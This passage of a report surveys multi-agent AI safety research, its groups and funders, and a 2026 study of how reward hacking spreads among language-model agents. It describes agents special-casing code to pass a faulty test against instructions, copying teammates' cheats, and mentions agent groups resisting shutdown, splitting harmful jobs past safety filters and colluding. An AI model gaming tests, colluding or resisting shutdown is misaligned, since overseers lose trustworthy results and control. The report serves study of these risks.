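Somebody also has to run the identity register and operate the brakes. A government, a company or the network itself could take over these central systems and use them against everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues call for accountable and incorruptible governors but don't explain how to get them.

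Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the case for several layers depends on the layers failing for different reasons. But the plan uses AI systems to judge contracts and help monitor the market. If those systems run on the same model as the traders, one flaw could affect them all. Using monitors from a different model family, as Anderson advises, would help, but Tomašev and colleagues do not require this.

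Incentives also work only on agents that respond to them. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had ten language-model agents compete in a simulation for "karma", the points users earn on a discussion site. The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. Yet Gemma 3 27B made harmful choices 91.7 percent of the time and finished last. A real market might eventually push such an agent out, but it could do a lot of damage first. A tax would probably work better on agents that plan ahead, but those agents are also the most able to find loopholes.

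The patchwork may also turn out differently from what Tomašev and colleagues described. When they were writing, most models could not finish software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. The strongest models of late 2026 often complete tasks that would take a person a day or more, so there is less need to combine narrow specialists to get general ability. Many of today's teams are copies of one model working for one owner, who can give them instructions directly, so a market with prices and reputations adds little. The plan would become much more relevant if agents from different owners started doing business on a large scale, but monitoring groups as well as individual agents makes sense in either case.

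### The people behind the work

Joel Leibo links most of these projects. He was first author on the original Melting Pot paper in 2021, worked on Concordia, and helped organize both contests. The testbed team has been fairly stable. Five of the ten people who wrote the 2021 paper, including Leibo, were still at DeepMind when they co-wrote the Concordia contest paper, published in December 2025.

*Distributional AGI Safety* has five authors, all at DeepMind, and none of them worked on the 2021 paper. So the change of focus came at least partly from other researchers taking up the subject, while the testbed team carried on. There is some overlap between the two groups, as one of the five, Simon Osindero, also co-wrote the first Concordia paper.

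Thore Graepel, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, left for Altos Labs, a cell-rejuvenation company, where he led computational science and AI. By October 2025 he had returned to DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Allan Dafoe, who led *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, also works at DeepMind. He did not co-write the main Melting Pot or Concordia papers or *Distributional AGI Safety*, so he has influenced the field more through the *Open Problems* agenda and the foundation's board.

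People have also moved between the company and its partners. Chandler Smith, who ran the Concordia contest as the foundation's research engineer, now lists DeepMind as an affiliation alongside his doctorate at Oxford. Akbir Khan, who helped organize the Melting Pot contest, had joined Anthropic by the time the results came out.

### What DeepMind does not disclose

DeepMind does not publish a budget or staff count for multi-agent research. The only known sums are the small amounts for the contests and the total for the joint call, and DeepMind's announcement of the call does not give its own share. Author lists are a poor guide to staffing, because they include people who spent a few weeks on a project and omit engineers who may have spent a year. Nobody outside the company can tell whether DeepMind committed more staff and computing power to the work in 2025 and 2026 or only published more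 papers.

It is also unclear whether DeepMind uses these tools on its own products. The multi-agent tests that Anderson found when he searched developers' system cards in August 2026 did not include Melting Pot or Concordia. DeepMind may run such tests privately, but it has published little evidence that its multi-agent research affects decisions about releasing Gemini, its main family of models.

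## Which other groups and funders entered the field?

At least four more groups started after 2020 with the interaction of AI systems as a main subject. They are a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, a research group in Prague, a small institute spread across Oxford, Stanford and Austin, and Softmax, a company that runs online games for AI agents. None of them is large. Bigger funders entered the field later, as companies began deploying agents widely. In June 2026, several of these funders jointly offered up to $10 million for multi-agent safety research, several times what the Cooperative AI Foundation gives away in a year. The earlier organizations seem to have had more influence on what the money is for than on when it arrived.

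| Group | Began | Known funding | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | 2022 | $3.5 million in founding gifts | A professor with postdocs and doctoral students |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | 2022 | $706,000 in 2025 | At least five researchers |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | September 2025 | AI Safety Fund grant, amount not public | Five visiting posts at launch |
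| Softmax | 2025 | Private backers | 23 |

### Game theory at Carnegie Mellon

Vincent Conitzer started the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab when he moved from Duke University to Carnegie Mellon University in the fall of 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its main donor, Macroscopic Ventures, provided the initial funding, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. Conitzer said at the time that independent AI systems rarely interacted, but that he expected them to interact much more.

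Conitzer (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, called the lab's subject "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". He was especially interested in how AI systems differ from people and whether those differences could help avoid such tragedies. One difference is that software can have exact copies. Suppose the pumps on the two farms run identical programs, and each program has this information. Each can infer that the other will make the same decision, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, and it limits its pumping. Many game theorists reject this argument on the grounds that A's decision does not cause B's, and that A still does better by pumping hard whatever B does.

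A 2023 paper by Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld has had some influence on funders. The research agenda for the $10 million call cites its point that people can copy, simulate and inspect AI agents, which complicates familiar ways of establishing trust but also allows new ones. Carnegie Mellon University's page on Conitzer still lists him as the lab's director.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak launched the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague in 2022. Its launch post listed Critch and Krueger's multi/multi program among the work most closely related to its own. The group's basic concept is the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI. Most researchers study one interface and assume that the others can wait, but the group expected the interfaces to affect each other strongly.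 For example, an AI system that serves its owner faithfully and is very good at persuasion would solve a problem at one interface but cause trouble in politics.

The group's main theoretical project concerns hierarchical agency, in which agents consist of other agents. For example, a company, its departments and its employees can all have goals, and a department may compete with the company for an employee's loyalty. Game theory describes rivals on the same level well, but the founders thought nobody had an equally good theory of how a whole relates to its parts. Such a theory would help in deciding whether a swarm of AI agents has goals of its own. It has been slow to arrive, and in November 2024 a post following up on the launch still called hierarchical agency "a missing piece in AI alignment".

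Another project dealt with people whose own desires conflict. A smoker who wants to quit also wants a cigarette, so "do what he wants" is ambiguous. An AI system that has to satisfy him might do so more easily by making his desires more consistent than by serving both, and the founders thought that putting people under this kind of pressure could be dangerous.

One commenter on the launch post gave what he called the "reigning orthodoxy", that the interface between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than any other. If so, the Prague group was working on less urgent problems, but it doesn't follow that solving the hardest problem would also solve the others.

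Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists Kulveit, Gavenčiak and at least three others, and still names the interaction of advanced AI systems as one of the group's subjects. According to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group*, the group received $706,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, including $306,000 in matching funds. Gavenčiak co-wrote the foundation's 2025 risk report and, with Hyland, Jarne Ornia and others, *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. That paper argues that developers should embrace resource limits and the spread of AI across many agents. Like most of the group's work on this subject, it presents an argument rather than an experiment.

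### Oversight without an overseer

The Institute for Decentralized AI, a project of the Cosmos Institute, was announced in September 2025. *Call for Funded Academic Visitors at Oxford and Stanford* (Yu, 2025) describes the new institute's mission as building protocols, standards and tools for AI that no single party owns or can switch off.

The Institute for Decentralized AI gave two reasons for its work. The first was the danger of leaving advanced AI to a few companies. The second, closer to multi-agent safety, was that agents that use the internet already form a network, and their owners have little reason to hand oversight to a central controller, so safety measures must work without one. The institute wanted to develop these measures while there were still few agents, and complained that most companies deployed agents with no access controls or proper logs. One line of research is federated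 anomaly detection, in which many owners watch for strange behavior and combine what they learn.

The institute's first funding came from the AI Safety Fund, which the leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. ARIA, a British research agency, now funds the institute's Dovetail project, which aims to automate the design of protocols for interactions between agents. In 2026, the institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation held a gathering at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The institute's projects are more visible than its results so far, which is not surprising after 15 months.

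### Softmax and its games

Emmett Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and briefly ran OpenAI, started Softmax in 2025 with David Bloomin and Adam Goldstein. The company's central claim, stated in its *Who we are*, is that agents that stay aligned with people are the kind that stay aligned with each other. Shear said on the investment firm a16z's podcast that trying to control and steer AI is the wrong approach. He wants AI systems to care about people and hopes to achieve this by having them learn in groups.

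The claim is attractive but questionable. OpenAI's swarm stayed very cohesive while it attacked Hugging Face. Agents, like people, can be loyal to each other at the expense of everyone else, so Softmax would have to show that its agents apply what they learn about teammates to outsiders.

Its first test was a game called Cogs vs Clips. The agents on a team have different jobs, such as mining and scouting, and they communicate only by moving and showing simple symbols like a heart. Softmax gave each team one score, so the agents had to work out shared conventions to do well. The game measures coordination among teammates with the same goal, which is easier than cooperation between agents whose interests conflict.

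The company's *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) tested language models on a dilemma from a popular online poll. Everyone presses either a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Agarwal compared models from the same family at different levels of reasoning effort and warned that the results weren't conclusive.

Softmax has since retired its original software package in favor of a platform called Coworld, according to PyPI's *cogames*. By October 2026 it was offering leagues of multiplayer games in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate, and anyone could add a game. This closely resembles what Encultured AI planned in 2022. The biologist Michael Levin influenced both companies: Goldstein worked in his laboratory, and Encultured's founders admired his research on cells. But Encultured wanted ordinary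 people playing for fun, while Softmax invites people to bring a coding agent and improve it. Softmax's approach may be a sounder business, but it tests safety less directly and could simply produce more capable agents.

Softmax lists 23 people, including its two remaining founders. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists Softmax and Kulveit under the same approach to alignment, and estimates that the whole approach has 5 to 10 full-time researchers. Softmax's staff alone exceeds that number, but many of the 23 are engineers, designers or operations staff. The company does not name its backers on its website. A partner at the investment firm Lionheart Ventures sits on its board.

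### The first larger funders

Some larger funders had begun to support this research on a modest scale before the joint call. The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. In late 2024, it asked for proposals on evaluating AI agents. It made 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, an average of a little over $450,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. At least two were for multi-agent safety. The Institute for Decentralized AI received a grant to work on oversight of agent networks, and the University of Toronto received one to study how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents.

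The Foresight Institute, an older American charity, also made small grants for the safety of multi-agent systems and lists the Cooperative AI Foundation among its past projects. Its newer call, *Coordination and accountability*, is based on the idea that when all parties respect each other's boundaries, each has a protected position to fall back on and can therefore risk cooperating. Encultured's founders had wanted researchers to study boundaries for a similar reason.

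ARIA has by far the most money. Its *Funded projects* describes Scaling Trust, a program of nearly £50 million for AI agents that coordinate securely on people's behalf. That is more than four times the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding pledge. ARIA wants agents to make contracts with each other without a middleman. On the two farms, A's agent could then prove its promise to restrain the pump instead of just making it.

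The first projects approach this mainly through computer security and cryptography. A Cambridge team embeds watermarks in the movements of robots. Another project tests how well agents can take apart and check the cryptographic protocols that secure messages depend on. Theorists are working on "self-proving" models, which give a proof with each answer so the recipient can check it without trusting the model. ARIA plans to have the finished tools compete under attack in an online arena. Much of this would be useful for multi-agent safety, but the program also pays for other work, such as manufacturing data, so less than the full £50 million is going into the field.

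### The $10 million call

Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced their joint funding call on 11 June 2026, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds scientific research, runs the process. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for an exploratory project or up to $1 million for a more ambitious one, over one to two years. Companies could take part only as partners of a university or nonprofit. The deadline was 8 August, though the Cooperative AI Foundation announced it as 9 August.

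The funders promised that they would decide in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website listed no posts about awards by 26 October, and no awards seem to have been made public by early December.

The agenda has four parts. The first is testbeds, which the funders consider a bottleneck for the rest. They want environments where agents running on the strongest models interact for long periods with realistic tools, memory and budgets. The second is the science of agent networks. Researchers might test whether a group can do something dangerous that its members can't do alone, such as resisting a shutdown or splitting a harmful job into pieces that each pass a safety filter.

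The third part is the infrastructure that agents use to identify each other and build reputations. Reputation works for people partly because they can't easily change identity, but the owner of an agent with a bad reputation can delete it and start a new copy. The funders prefer to strengthen existing protocols because replacing ones that companies already use would be difficult. The last part is oversight, which includes detecting collusion, tracing failures to the agents that caused them, and building ways to slow or stop networks that become unstable.

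In the full agenda, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners rule out funding for work on "toy systems", including classical game theory without a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. This rule would have excluded Critch's proofs about programs playing a single prisoner's dilemma, and probably much of what the foundation funded in its first years. They also rule out AI that helps people cooperate with each other, which was one of the original aims of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and work on making agents better at cooperating unless it has a clear safety purpose. They also will not fund solutions that need a single owner in charge of all the agents.

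### How large the call is

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants came to about $2.3 million in 2023 and $1.3 million in 2024. The partners' full $10 million would come to $5 million a year if spread over the two years a project can last, about two to four times the foundation's yearly grants. Their largest possible award, $1 million, is twice the largest grant the foundation had published by mid-2025. The full amount could fund 10 projects of that size or 33 at $300,000.

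The funders may not find enough good proposals. The foundation funded only three proposals from its 2024 call, and the new call is worth about 12 times as much as those three grants. This time, though, the agenda is much more specific than the foundation's was, larger grants may attract established laboratories that ignored the earlier call, and more young researchers know the subject. But the requirements are also stricter. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants in its guidelines to show "philanthropic fit", meaning that some failure of markets or coordination makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

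### Why the funders came in 2026

Funders mostly explain their interest by saying that agents with different owners are starting to interact on shared systems. Google DeepMind expects millions of these agents soon and says their interactions are becoming complex faster than safety research can keep up. The work is also urgent because once companies settle on protocols for agents, everyone has to use the same ones, and adding safety later becomes hard.

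The funders also argue that most safety tests examine models in isolation and so miss how models behave in groups. Researchers tested this claim in a large experiment five months after the call.

### How cheating spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. For example, a test of an addition program might expect 2 + 2 to be 5, so correct code would fail. An agent could cheat by writing code that adds normally but returns 5 for that one question. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

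Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. In most experiments Vaid put a cheat into the record and changed one detail at a time. The results below come from several of these experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

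| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An audit has reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Accepted cheat, plus a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| Unlabeled cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |

The same model with the same rule went from almost never cheating to almost always cheating when only its view of a teammate's work changed. Testing the agent alone would not have revealed this.

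Vaid then looked at larger groups. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate was only 12 percent after three rounds.

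The habit only sometimes carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record was empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

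### What explains the copying

Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents often cited acceptance as their reason for copying. It also explains why a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, so the first cheats had little to do with being in a team.

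A cheat in the record also shows an agent how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. This probably explains much of why agents copied rejected cheats. A working cheat with no author attached raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, a real effect but much smaller than that of an accepted cheat in a team's record.

The study's count of 20,111 agents is a little misleading because it counts an agent again in every round. Without the repeats, the total is about 12,400. Five of the six models are OpenAI's, and gpt-5.6-luna accounts for four-fifths of the agents. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

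That last result may not mean that good training of individual models is enough, because the ranking of models seems to depend on the setting. In another 2026 study cited by Vaid, Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A developer therefore can't rely on one good result.

The experiment supports the funders' case for testing agents in groups. It provides much less evidence about agents with different owners, which are the main focus of their funding call, because all of Vaid's agents worked under the same instructions on a shared record. Vaid's main advice is to accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and to let warnings reach the team before anything is accepted. Whoever runs the record could make both changes immediately, but the call excludes remedies that depend on such a person.

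### Whether the money followed the agents

The organizations of 2021 may have had little to do with the arrival of new funders, who might have come anyway once companies started selling agents. The timing supports this. The two founding texts were more than five years old when the call opened, and in the meantime the Carnegie Mellon lab's founding money had come from donors already committed to the field. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on agents a few months before the foundation published its risk report, so the report cannot have prompted that request. ARIA's program grew out of cryptography. Vaid cites the risk report as background, but takes the programming problems from an unrelated benchmark and the theory from social psychology.

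The contents of the joint call are better evidence of the earlier organizations' influence. The call cites the two founding texts, the risk report and Clifton's 2020 agenda. For tests of whether groups of agents resist shutdown, it cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that came out of the foundation's programs. Its emphasis on different owners, collusion and credible commitments also goes back to 2020. The foundation helped write the call, so these overlaps are unsurprising, but Schmidt Sciences and ARIA did not have to join.

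The foundation also contributed to the field through the people it funded. It paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt's first post at Oxford, where he now runs the Oxford Witt Lab, which works on trust in AI generally and the security of multi-agent systems in particular. Researchers with that background can apply for the new funding straight away.

Without the earlier organizations, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA would most likely still have paid for research on AI agents by 2026, since both had programs that covered agents. But that research might well have concentrated on security and on teams of agents with one owner, which companies already have good commercial reasons to fund.
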